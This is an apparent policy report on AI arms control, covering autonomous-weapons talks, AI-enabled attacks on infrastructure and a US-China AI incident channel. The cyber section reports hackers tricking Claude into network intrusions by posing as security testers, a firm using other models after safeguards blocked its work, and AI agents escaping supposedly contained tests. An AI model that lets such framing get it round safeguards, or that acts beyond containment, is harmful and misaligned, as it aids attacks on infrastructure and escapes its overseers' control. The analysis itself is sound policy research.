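The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants a broader ban. ICRC (2026) recommends prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people directly, and restricting the rest to "military objectives by nature". A tank qualifies, whereas a house becomes a lawful target only because of how the enemy uses it. These limits would be clearer than a general duty to comply with the law. Software may recognise a tank by its shape, but a person's appearance often does not reveal whether he is a fighter, a civilian or a soldier trying to surrender.

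China would ban much less. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), a 2022 Chinese working paper defined unacceptable weapons by five traits: they are lethal, allow no human intervention, cannot be stopped, have indiscriminate effects, and evolve in ways that nobody controls. The ban would apply only to weapons with all five traits, so a manufacturer could avoid it by adding an off switch. Few armies would want a weapon with all five. China would allow other autonomous weapons as long as they had "appropriate" human involvement.

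### What human control would require

The United States has long objected to the phrase "human control". Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which can vary with the weapon and the mission. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), American delegates proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead of control as recently as March 2026. A commander exercises judgement when deciding to launch a weapon, but control suggests that someone can also affect what it does afterwards. The September text uses both words, and the United States accepted it.

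The December draft describes most fully what control could mean in practice. Before an attack, lawyers would review the weapon, engineers would test it in realistic conditions, and operators would learn its limits. Commanders would restrict the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. During the attack, the system could not significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention. Someone would have to be able to deactivate it in time, or it would need a built-in mechanism to destroy or disable itself. If a drone lost its radio link, only the built-in mechanism would work. Afterwards, states would investigate possible violations and hold individuals responsible.

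Governments left some of these measures for later. At a preparatory meeting in September, France listed what the agreed text still lacked, including reviews of modified weapons, limits on systems that change their own mission parameters, technical standards for tests, and practical rules on accountability. Panama said the text also lacked practical guidance on applying human judgement and control. Both statements appear in the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

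None of the measures requires a person to approve each attack. Italy understood the agreed text to mean that people may exercise control "directly or indirectly", and Turkey declared that it did not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. Control could therefore consist mostly of decisions made before launch. This may be enough for a munition that searches an empty stretch of sea for ten minutes, since its commander can foresee almost everything it might meet. If the same munition circled a town for a day, the commander would know little by evening about who was below. Human control would depend largely on limits on time and place, but the draft sets no figure for either.

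### The Geneva talks

The experts adopted their text by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The text was not a treaty, and the experts had deliberately left open whether it would become one. The CCW's Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November, had to decide that and what the group should do next.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the group negotiate a binding protocol within a year. On 23 October the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the conference's committee on the subject, proposed a slower timetable. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) details both plans. The table compares them with the American proposal and the final decision.

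| Plan | Time for talks | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| Seven countries | 25 days, ending in 2027 | Draft of a binding protocol |
| Schialer | 15 days in 2027 and 15 in 2028 | Draft of a binding protocol |
| United States | Five more years | Voluntary guidelines |
| Final decision, 21 November | 2027 and 2028 | An instrument that may or may not be binding |

On 29 October, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted on a resolution calling on the CCW to move to negotiations. Løvold reports that 163 countries voted for it, nine abstained, and five voted against: the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea. The opponents were isolated, but the vote could not force them to negotiate because the CCW decides by consensus.

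Russia told the preparatory meeting in September that existing law fully applied to weapons with AI and that there was no convincing reason for new restrictions. It accepted that human control was important but wanted each state to choose its form. It also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. The United States has likewise argued that the law already requires human judgement where it matters, and that a fixed standard would handicap its forces against enemies who ignored it. Its delegates praised the September text and asked for several years to work out the legal and technical details.

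China's position is more ambiguous. China says it supports a binding treaty "when conditions are ripe", by which it means after states have agreed on definitions and scope. It abstained in 2025 when 156 countries backed a UN resolution on the subject. The September text weakens China's case for waiting because it contains an agreed definition. But the definition is only a working one, so China can still argue that conditions are not ripe.

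At the conference, Russia opposed formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegates continued talks informally. Two EU diplomats said Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*). France wanted a text with binding and non-binding parts. In the final hours, the countries that had pushed for a treaty softened their demands because, according to a Brazilian diplomat, they feared leaving with nothing.

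On 21 November, the delegates instructed the group of experts to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument on autonomous weapons and report back in 2028. Jurist, a legal news service, reports that states will decide only at the end of the drafting whether the instrument becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays a report in the *Guardian*, says the talks collapsed, while Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the same result a "significant step forward". The accounts differ because the outcome fell short of the mandate most countries wanted, which would have led to a binding treaty, but went beyond the group's previous task of formulating "elements" of a possible instrument. The group must now draft the instrument itself. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree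 to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, acknowledged both readings, describing a glass "half full or half empty".

The talks moved forward, but the new mandate does not yet restrain anyone. Any party can block the text in 2028 or insist that it be voluntary. Meanwhile, armies may continue to develop and deploy autonomous weapons under existing law.

### The leaders' pledges

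Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a narrower promise in Lima on 16 November 2024, affirming that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the point in their accounts of the meeting. The promise still allows AI in the systems that warn of an attack or recommend a response. A president with a few minutes to decide, and little to go on except a machine's analysis, would still formally be in control. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France had gone further, promising to keep people in control of every action critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons.

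Neither side can inspect the other's nuclear command system to check the pledge, and neither is likely to allow it. The pledge may hold anyway, because a leader has little to gain from a machine that can start a nuclear war without permission. Automation is more tempting to a government that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack and wants to guarantee retaliation. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, Perimeter, for that case, and Russia has not joined the pledge.

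Donald Trump and Xi reportedly agreed to limits on military AI that go beyond nuclear weapons when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The evidence comes from the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who described the agreement on CNBC the next day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) describes a pledge about "major" military strikes and notes that neither side has explained how it will work.

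The official Chinese account is vaguer. In its Russian-language version, Xinhua's *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), Xi calls for keeping AI under human control. His call is consistent with what Bessent described, but it does not mention weapons and is his own proposal rather than a joint commitment. Biden's pledge with Xi had firmer support because both governments described it in similar words.

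The newer pledge's scope depends on whether it covers "any" military decision or only "major" ones. If it covers any decision, a ship's gun that fires at a missile in automatic mode might violate it, and neither navy is likely to give up such guns. If it covers only major ones, most attacks by small drones fall outside it, and nobody has said how large an action must be to count. "Involved" is also weaker than "in control", because a general who orders a swarm of drones into an area is involved in everything they do there, even if no person sees the targets.

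The pledge had no visible effect at the Geneva conference, which ended two days after the leaders met. The United States had been arguing there for voluntary guidelines. The pledge may be most useful later, if diplomats from either country can cite it to support a more precise rule.

### Battlefield value

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, asked why states have restricted some weapons and not others. They found that restraint is more likely when a weapon seems horrible and has little military value. It also helps if the line between permitted and forbidden weapons is clear, if states can verify compliance, and if only a few countries need to join for the agreement to work. The CCW's 1995 ban on blinding lasers had several of these advantages. Armies did not depend on the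 lasers, the injury horrified people, and the rule was simple.

Autonomous weapons have military value. Both armies in Ukraine jam radio links, so a drone that can complete an attack without a radio link is more likely to reach its target. Autonomy also lets weapons react faster than people can, and may let one operator direct many drones. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, cites geopolitical tension and the interests of defence industries as reasons governments remained divided in March. The Pentagon created an Autonomous Warfare Command in October, a month before the Review Conference.

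But armies need autonomy most against missiles, drones and vehicles, which the Red Cross proposal would still allow as targets. Commanders also already have reason to avoid unpredictable weapons, which could attack their own troops. Armies would therefore lose less from a narrow ban than from a ban on all autonomy. Still, drones in Ukraine often hunt soldiers on foot, and an army that expects heavy jamming may not want to give up the ability to do this autonomously.

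### A setting that inspectors cannot see

A drone's autonomy can lie entirely in its software, so inspectors would learn little by looking at the drone. The definition's focus on capability makes their job harder, because they would have to establish what a weapon could do, not just how its owner uses it.

Letting a rival read a weapon's code might help, but it would also show the rival how to deceive or jam the weapon. Turkey has declared that nothing in the September text requires states to share source code or training data. For now, each state judges its own weapons through legal reviews, and China and the United States both reveal little about theirs.

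Scharre and Lamberth suggest restricting weapons' physical characteristics or observable behaviour instead. For example, inspectors might check that a type of drone has no processor powerful enough to recognise targets, though such processors are becoming smaller and cheaper. States could also demonstrate their safeguards to each other in tests, or keep sealed records of the commands behind each attack. These records would help investigators after a suspected violation only if the army had not altered them and was willing to hand them over.

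Weak verification may also be less dangerous here than in an agreement on frontier models. If one country secretly enabled target selection on its drones, a rival with similar drones could often do the same within weeks, so the cheater would be unlikely to keep its advantage for long. That makes a promise without inspections easier to accept, although a country that expects a short war may care a great deal about the first few weeks.

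### When approval becomes a formality

A rule that requires human approval achieves little if the person approves everything. During the first phase of the war in Gaza, an Israeli system called Lavender generated tens of thousands of potential human targets. Operators often spent about 20 seconds on each before authorising a strike, according to *Human Responsibility Retained*, which also cites a reported error rate of 10 percent. At that speed, one person could approve 10,000 targets in about 56 hours. If the reviews caught none of the errors, about 1,000 of those approvals would be mistakes.

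Lavender recommended targets but did not fire at them, so the CCW definition would not cover it. An army could face strict rules for a drone that selects a single truck, but those rules would not apply to its software that proposes thousands of people to bomb. The pledge Bessent described might cover such software because it concerns decisions more than weapons, but an operator who looks at a name for 20 seconds would already count as "involved".

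The December draft asks states to reduce automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output without checking it. A stronger rule could set a minimum time for each decision or cap the number of targets one person may approve in a day. Armies could also insert known errors into target lists and measure how many the operators catch. Such rules would deliberately slow an army down, and governments would probably resist them most during a large war. The United States replies that the right level of judgement varies. A crew defending a ship from drones has less time than an operator choosing targets in a city. This is a good argument against applying the same limit to every weapon, but it doesn't rule out a minimum decision time for planned attacks on people.

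### Treaties without the major powers

Geith (2026), in *Lowest Common Denominator*, studied the CCW negotiations with a new dataset and found that several great powers consistently oppose new regulation. Weaker states have responded by forming coalitions. Consensus rules usually encourage states to compromise, but Geith concludes that great-power opposition and coalitions together hinder this. The last night in Geneva only partly fits that conclusion, because the coalition did make concessions, though its opponents gave up less.

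India and South Africa nevertheless warned in September against moving the talks elsewhere, since separate forums could produce competing rules. South Korea stressed the need to include all the major states. The consensus rule gives those states a reason to stay, because they cannot be outvoted. Frustrated governments could write a treaty without them, as they did with landmines.

In 1996 the parties to the CCW tightened their rules on landmines but did not ban them. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate separately, and 122 countries signed a ban on anti-personnel mines in Ottawa in December 1997. More than 160 eventually joined, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out. The legal trade in these mines almost ended, and the United States largely stopped using them, so the treaty influenced at least one country that never joined. The war in Ukraine showed the treaty's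 limits. Russia laid mines on a large scale, the United States sent some to Ukraine in 2024, and Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the treaty between December 2025 and February 2026 because they feared a Russian attack.

The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding instrument on autonomous weapons during the Review Conference, according to Jurist. But compliance would be harder to verify than under the landmine treaty. A landmine is a recognisable object that a country can destroy in front of witnesses, whereas autonomy may be added to a weapon through a software update. Landmines had also become less important to the richest armies by 1997, while autonomous weapons are becoming more important to them. A treaty without the major powers could discourage smaller countries from buying the weapons and make allied armies reluctant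 to use them together, but it would not directly limit what the United States, China or Russia builds.

A major power can also join a treaty that it did not initially support. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons. Its supporters then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority. China abstained in that vote but joined the treaty in 2020. But the treaty did not require China to give up any of its own weapons.

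## Protecting power grids, banks and hospitals from AI-driven attack

All members of the United Nations have accepted that states should not use cyberattacks to damage each other's critical infrastructure in peacetime. The rule dates from 2015, is voluntary and does not mention AI. Since then, hackers whom American agencies link to China have entered American power, water and transport networks, and AI has made such intrusions faster and cheaper. Governments that want a stronger agreement disagree about which facilities it should protect and how to prove who attacked them. Their armed forces may also want to keep the access they already have to rivals' networks.

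### The rule of 2015

In a United Nations report (2015), experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, recommended that a state should not carry out or knowingly support a cyber operation that is "contrary to its obligations under international law" and "intentionally damages critical infrastructure or otherwise impairs" its use. ICT4Peace's *Recommendations contained in paragraph 13 of the 2015 report* (2021) reprints the wording.

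That December, the General Assembly called on all states to follow the report. In 2021 states reaffirmed the rule and gave medical facilities, energy, water and financial services as examples of what it protects. Another UN working group finished its talks in July 2025. According to IISD, a Canadian research institute, the group's final report describes the norms as voluntary and non-binding, calls for AI systems and their training data to be kept secure, and outlines a permanent forum for further talks. None of these texts provides for inspections or penalties.

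The rule permits ordinary spying and some wartime attacks. A state that copies a power company's files has damaged nothing, and the law of armed conflict allows attacks on military objectives, which may include a power station that supplies an air base. The rule's wording is least clear about preparation for an attack. Hackers who plant tools in a water company's network have not yet impaired anything, even if they could use those tools to stop the pumps in a future war.

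### What AI changes

Most serious intrusions exploit flaws in software. The most valuable flaws are zero-days, which the software's maker does not know about and so has not fixed. Finding one and turning it into a working attack used to take scarce experts weeks or months, which limited how many targets even a large state could attack.

Models learned much of this work within about a year. The AI security firm Irregular found that frontier models scored near zero on expert-level attack challenges until mid-2025 and 60 percent by late autumn, Just Security reports. In 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 73 percent of the UK AI Security Institute's expert-level challenges. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) reports that it was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step network intrusion. The model still struggled against a well-protected network with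 active defenders.

A model can go from usually failing a task this long to usually succeeding without a large improvement at any single step. Suppose it succeeds at each step 95 percent of the time and cannot retry. It will complete all 32 steps in 19 percent of its attempts (0.95³²). If it succeeds at each step 99 percent of the time, it will complete them all in 72 percent.

AI also lets fewer people carry out an attack. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers had tricked Claude into breaking into networks by presenting the work as legitimate security testing. It attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group and estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90 percent of the work. Csernatoni and Pawlak think that states with few skilled hackers could soon run sophisticated operations this way and that criminals may follow as models spread.

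Water and power companies were already vulnerable before AI-driven attacks. In July 2026, at least 12 American states reported attacks on the industrial controllers of water utilities, and some operators lost control of their equipment and then lost water pressure. *Changing China's Cyber Calculus* (Ferren 2026) links these attacks to Iran-backed hackers. In August, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned that hackers were using an AI-generated script against such controllers. Attacking a poorly protected water plant does not require a frontier model, so limiting frontier models alone would not protect it.

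Defenders can use AI too. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public and gave it first to organisations that maintain critical software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers found them. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* predicts an early advantage for attackers and a later one for defenders. It also describes how Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used Chinese models to analyse a break-in after the safeguards on Anthropic's models blocked the work.

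Infrastructure may be the last to benefit from better cyber defence. A hospital cannot easily switch off its scanners for an update, and a power company must test each software fix in case it causes a blackout. In *The Cyber Gap*, a September 2026 report for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Ferren, Segal and Doshi warn that AI tools can now find and exploit flaws faster than defenders can patch them.

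### Which facilities count

Each state decides what infrastructure is critical. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The 2015 GGE Report* cited this early on as a reason to doubt how much the UN rule clarified. The United States recognises 16 critical sectors, which include casinos, hotels and weapons manufacturers as well as hospitals and dams. China is unlikely to promise not to attack the American arms industry in a war.

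A shorter list of protected facilities would be easier to accept but harder to apply, because one substation may supply both a hospital and a naval base, and one cloud company may store both medical records and military logistics data. Negotiators could instead protect services, for example by banning any operation that cuts power to a hospital. To comply, attackers would need to know what depends on each network they disrupt, and even the network's owner may not know that.

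Banks are a special case because the major powers depend on the same financial system. In 2017, researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, proposed that the G20 countries promise not to corrupt financial institutions' data. China and the United States would both suffer if banks could no longer trust their records. North Korea, which sanctions have largely cut off from international banking, has much less to lose.

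### Volt Typhoon and the military value of access

Hackers whom Microsoft calls Volt Typhoon have been entering infrastructure networks on the US mainland and Guam, a Pacific island with large American bases, since mid-2021. Microsoft concluded in 2023, with medium confidence, that the group was preparing to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis, according to Bamber and Shelley's *Major Cyber Incident* (2026). CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the FBI assessed in *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024) that Chinese state hackers were seeking to "pre-position themselves" for destructive attacks in a major crisis or conflict. These hackers had entered communications, energy, transport and water networks, according to the US transport security agency (TSA, 2024).

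China denies responsibility. Its foreign ministry called the 2023 warning disinformation, and a Chinese state cybersecurity centre argued in 2024 that Volt Typhoon was a criminal ransomware group. In April 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that, at a private meeting in Geneva the previous December, Chinese officials had linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. The remarks were indirect, but the American delegates took them as an admission.

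The argument that Volt Typhoon is preparing for sabotage rests partly on its choice of targets. Vish (2026), in *Cyber Redlines and China*, argues that access to a system with no espionage value can only be useful for harming civilians. This is persuasive for the controls of a small water plant, but less so for a telephone company or a defence contractor, which any intelligence service would want to spy on. Volt Typhoon has entered both kinds of network, so it may have more than one purpose.

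The United States has not been able to remove the hacking group Volt Typhoon. In early 2024 the FBI disrupted a network of hijacked devices that the hackers used to hide their origin. They then relied more on short chains of other people's routers and office equipment, which they could rebuild in less than two minutes. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of an American telecoms company, has notified hundreds of victims. *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites sources who say that Energy Department facilities and utilities were also affected.

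Armed forces want access to a rival's infrastructure networks before a war because they may not be able to get it quickly once one begins. If China attacked Taiwan, failures in ports, railways and telephone networks could delay American forces on their way to the Pacific. A promise to stay out of these networks in peacetime therefore deprives an army of a weapon it wants in wartime, even if the promise ends when the war starts. The United States has the same incentive. The *New York Times* reported in 2019 that American military hackers had placed code inside Russia's power grid.

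If AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, could break into a network in days instead of months, an army would have less reason to maintain access to it for years during peacetime. But the army's promise to leave would also be less reassuring, because it could return just as quickly.

### The Binance theft and the problem of proof

A computer's location is weak evidence of who is using it. In their 2015 report, the UN experts accepted that an operation's origin in a state's territory "may be insufficient in itself" to attribute it to that state. An attack by Volt Typhoon, for example, might reach its target from a router in an American home. Investigators therefore also compare the attackers' tools, habits and choice of victims, and governments add secret intelligence. Publishing that intelligence could convince other countries, but it could also show the attackers how to avoid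 detection next time.

The two sides of such a dispute can be far apart, as they were after hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, on 29 October 2026. Two days later the FBI announced that North Korea "was responsible" (Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*). On 3 November Kim Yo Jong, the sister of North Korea's leader, dismissed the accusation as "a trite provocation" (Kim and Kim, 2026, *North Korea denies involvement in Binance hack and criticizes FBI probe*).

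North Korea's record makes the FBI's account plausible. The blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis blames the country's government for almost 90 percent of the cryptocurrency lost to hackers in 2026. But outsiders could not easily check the evidence. Binance's chief executive said the attackers had destroyed their tools and traces. The FBI published the addresses that held the stolen funds, which helped companies block the money but did not show who controlled it. In *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026), Michael Barnhart, who tracks North Korean hackers, says the group quickly passes its loot to Chinese money launderers. Anyone following the money may therefore be watching different criminals.

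The role of AI is also disputed. "AI is just making hacking so much easier now," Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said in an interview quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026). Security experts believe that North Korean hackers use AI to research and deceive their targets (Constantin, *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*, 2026). Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues that AI was not essential to this attack. The attackers used a fake recruiter, a malicious file and stolen passwords, and "none of it required a model", he says in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. In his view, what was new was that they also used one of Binance's own AI tools to reach two more engineers' computers.

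The money then moved through about 12,000 cryptocurrency wallets, with a new one every 25 seconds. Even this was probably ordinary automation under human supervision, according to Tom Robinson of the analysis firm Elliptic. Negotiators of a treaty on "AI-driven attacks" would have to decide whether an attack counts if the only AI involved belonged to the victim. The treaty might also fail to cover the theft because governments could disagree about whether a cryptocurrency exchange is critical infrastructure.

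Csernatoni and Pawlak expect AI to make it harder to identify who carried out an attack, because a few people can direct thousands of AI agents and because machines can generate false clues. Attackers who use the same model may also leave similar code, which would hide the habits investigators use to identify them. But a hacker who rents a commercial model leaves records with its developer, and such records let Anthropic investigate the 2025 campaign. Developers have no such records when a hacker runs a downloaded model on private computers.

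Some responses can begin before the attacker is identified, though sanctions and retaliation cannot. The US Secret Service said that within minutes of the theft it had begun working with companies to freeze the stolen money, and by 2 November they had frozen about $3 billion. A utility can likewise isolate an infected network before anyone knows who infected it.

### The 2015 pledge between Obama and Xi

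In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for the benefit of its own firms. The promise did not cover spying for national security. Days before the summit, the *New York Times* reported that the two sides were also negotiating a promise not to be the first to cripple the other's infrastructure in peacetime. In the end they only welcomed a UN report that contained a general rule against such attacks.

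In 2016 the American security company FireEye reported that break-ins by groups it suspected of working from China had dropped by about 90 percent in two years. But the decline had begun in mid-2014, soon after American prosecutors charged five Chinese officers with commercial spying and more than a year before the pledge. Xi was also reorganising the armed forces and cracking down on corruption, which may have stopped officers from selling stolen secrets on the side. Some hackers may also have become harder to detect.

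The improvement did not last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said that China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement. The next month American prosecutors charged two men with stealing commercial secrets in association with China's Ministry of State Security. China denied the accusation. The pledge may have reinforced a decline for a year or two, but the evidence cannot show how much of the decline it caused.

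China had good reason to make a deal in 2015. The United States had threatened sanctions just before Xi's visit, and China could avoid them by giving up one kind of theft while keeping its other spying. Access to infrastructure is worth more to China's armed forces than that kind of theft, and Ferren and colleagues find that American attempts to deter China have not changed its behaviour. Vish also points to threats that Washington did not carry out. Biden warned Russia in 2021 to stop sheltering ransomware gangs, but the war in Ukraine took priority, and attacks on American infrastructure had risen again by 2023.

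### Three stronger agreements

States could extend the UN rule by listing protected facilities, banning autonomous attacks, or warning each other about security flaws.

| Agreement | Promise | Check | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected list | Neither side attacks the listed facilities or keeps access to them | Each side searches its own networks and reports intrusions | The accused denies it, or the list omits everything of military value |
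| Ban on autonomous attacks | No AI agent attacks infrastructure unless a person has approved the target | Study of the attack, AI developers' records | The victim cannot tell whether a person gave approval |
| Shared warnings | Each side reports serious flaws in widely used software | Comparison of warnings with the flaws used in later attacks | Governments keep the most useful flaws secret |

An agreement to protect listed targets can last. Every January since 1992, India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of nuclear sites that they have promised not to attack, even after the fighting of 1999 and 2025. But a cyber agreement would cover thousands of networks rather than a few sites, and an attacker could deny responsibility far more easily than a country that had launched a missile. In June 2021, Biden gave Vladimir Putin a list of 16 sectors that should be off limits to cyberattack. The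 list was a warning, not a mutual promise, and the later resurgence of ransomware suggests that it had little lasting effect.

A list that banned only attacks would not cover Volt Typhoon's main alleged activity, which American agencies say is preparing for one. Vish therefore wants the United States to treat any presence in certain civilian systems as unacceptable, whatever the intruder intended. If China agreed to a rule binding both sides, American hackers would also have to leave the same kinds of systems in China. The powers are most likely to agree on hospitals and small water plants, which matter little to the outcome of a war. They would probably keep their access to each other's ports and telephone networks.

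A list could also come with a duty to help investigate intrusions, which an accused country could meet without confessing. If American defenders found an intruder in a listed hospital, China might have a few days to help trace the connection and shut down any computers on its territory that were involved. Under the 2015 UN norms, states should already respond to requests for help. Repeated refusals would not prove guilt, but other governments could observe them without seeing secret intelligence. The pledge on trade secrets had no such test, so disputes about compliance depended on whose account of the hacking people believed.

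Supporters of a ban on autonomous attacks see them as a new kind of threat. Rosen and Kraprayoon, in *Cyberwar's New Frontier*, argue that existing laws and policies were not designed for AI agents and that governments need new norms. But a ban would have little effect on either test case, because hackers stole trade secrets by hand before 2015 and investigators describe disciplined human operators behind Volt Typhoon. The ban might also allow the 2025 campaign that used Claude, because people had chosen its targets. A victim who sees commands arriving on a network cannot tell whether an officer approved them. Unusual speed might suggest an AI agent, but the attacker could slow the agent down.

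Negotiators could make the ban easier to check by limiting it to agents that spread by themselves. Investigators can often tell from a copy of malicious software whether it spreads without instructions. States also have a selfish reason to avoid such weapons, which can spread back to the country that released them. In 2017 NotPetya, a program that the United States and Britain attributed to Russia's military, spread from Ukraine to shipping companies and factories around the world and also hit the Russian oil company Rosneft. AI agents have already entered real companies' systems during tests that were supposed to be contained, so an attacker could not be sure of controlling one. A ban on self-spreading agents would not cover most espionage and sabotage, but it would cover the operations most likely to cause unintended damage.

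Shared warnings have a different weakness, because they would reveal the undisclosed software flaws that cyber weapons depend on. American officials decide whether to disclose each flaw they find, and they keep some secret for intelligence work. Since 2021, China has required technology companies to report newly discovered flaws to the government within two days, which gives the state an early look at them. The Volt Typhoon hackers used several zero-days in network equipment, and an honest warning about those flaws would have ended their operations. Neither government would be likely to disclose such a flaw.

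AI may reduce what governments lose by sharing the software flaws they keep secret. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7 percent of a secret collection of flaws within a year. At that rate, 84 percent would still be secret after three years. If AI raised the rate to 50 percent a year, only about 13 percent would be. A government would then gain less by hoarding flaws and face a greater risk that a rival had found the same ones. It might still hoard them if its hackers could use each flaw quickly enough.

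The exchange could begin with products that both countries depend on, such as industrial controllers and open-source software. A government could send each warning to the product's maker, who would fix the flaw for all users, and use the incident channel agreed in September only for urgent cases. It would not have to share the AI model it used to find the flaw. That matters because Washington guards such models closely. In June 2026, according to Csernatoni and Pawlak, it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two of them. Each honest warning would let hospitals and utilities fix a flaw, even if the country that sent it kept others secret.

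## Warning the other side about AI incidents

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to open a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. It is meant to keep one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. It does not limit what either country may build or use. By early December neither government had said publicly which incidents count, who would send a warning or how quickly.

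### The September texts

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing in May but did not formalise it. On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent told reporters that Washington had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security, but did not explain how it would work (Lim and Kok, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026). China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue as part of that month's trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

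The US and Chinese governments each published results after Xi's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both passages on AI in full. They are three sentences each and almost identical. Both governments announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and the Chinese government "in November 2026".

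Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House also said the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". The Chinese text calls it AI throughout, but this difference matters much less than the lack of a definition of "incident".

The Chinese government separately listed an agreement between the two armed forces to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The two sides had already agreed on rules for crisis communication in 2015, so part of the work is to make those rules effective. They might use this military line instead of the AI channel to discuss a collision involving an autonomous drone, but neither government has explained how the two channels would work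 together.

### The exchange due in November

On 10 November Bessent said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing models. A week later the governments still had not announced a date for the exchange, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

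Xinhua's account of the leaders' meeting on 19 November mentions no session of the dialogue and no progress on the channel. AsiaOne's report on Bessent's remarks the next day about the leaders' pledge on military AI does not mention the dialogue either. On 24 November, a caption in an article by Gilad Abiri in Caixin, a Chinese business magazine, still described the exchange as due that month.

As of early December, neither government appears to have announced a session or published any result. Officials may have met privately in Shenzhen, or the governments may count the leaders' conversation as the exchange. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

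The November dialogue mattered because negotiators had left the details for it. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by China's state broadcaster, spoke to people close to the Chinese negotiating team for *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the November AI dialogue will discuss"). They said that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to take up specific problems in November. The account listed the open questions: how to grade risks, which incidents to report, how soon to report them, what information to include, and what to do if one side fails to report.

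### From detection to response

A warning has to pass through five steps, and none of them has a public rule.

| Step | What officials have said publicly | What a working rule would need |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A "serious" incident involving a country's own models | A list or scale of incidents |
| Sender | Nothing | A named office in each capital, staffed day and night |
| Content | Nothing | The system affected, the start time, and whether the activity has stopped |
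| Assessment | Nothing | A way to ask questions and check the answers |
| Follow-up | Nothing | A duty to stop the model, help the victim and report again |

The hardest step to agree on is which incidents should trigger a warning. Yuyuan Tantian's main examples are models that escape or slip out of control. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment wants the two sides to discuss incidents that cross borders or might do so, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). These approaches cover different incidents. For example, a model that escapes inside a Beijing laboratory is out of control but may never cross a border. If a criminal uses an American model to rob a Chinese bank, the incident crosses a border even though the model did what its user wanted.

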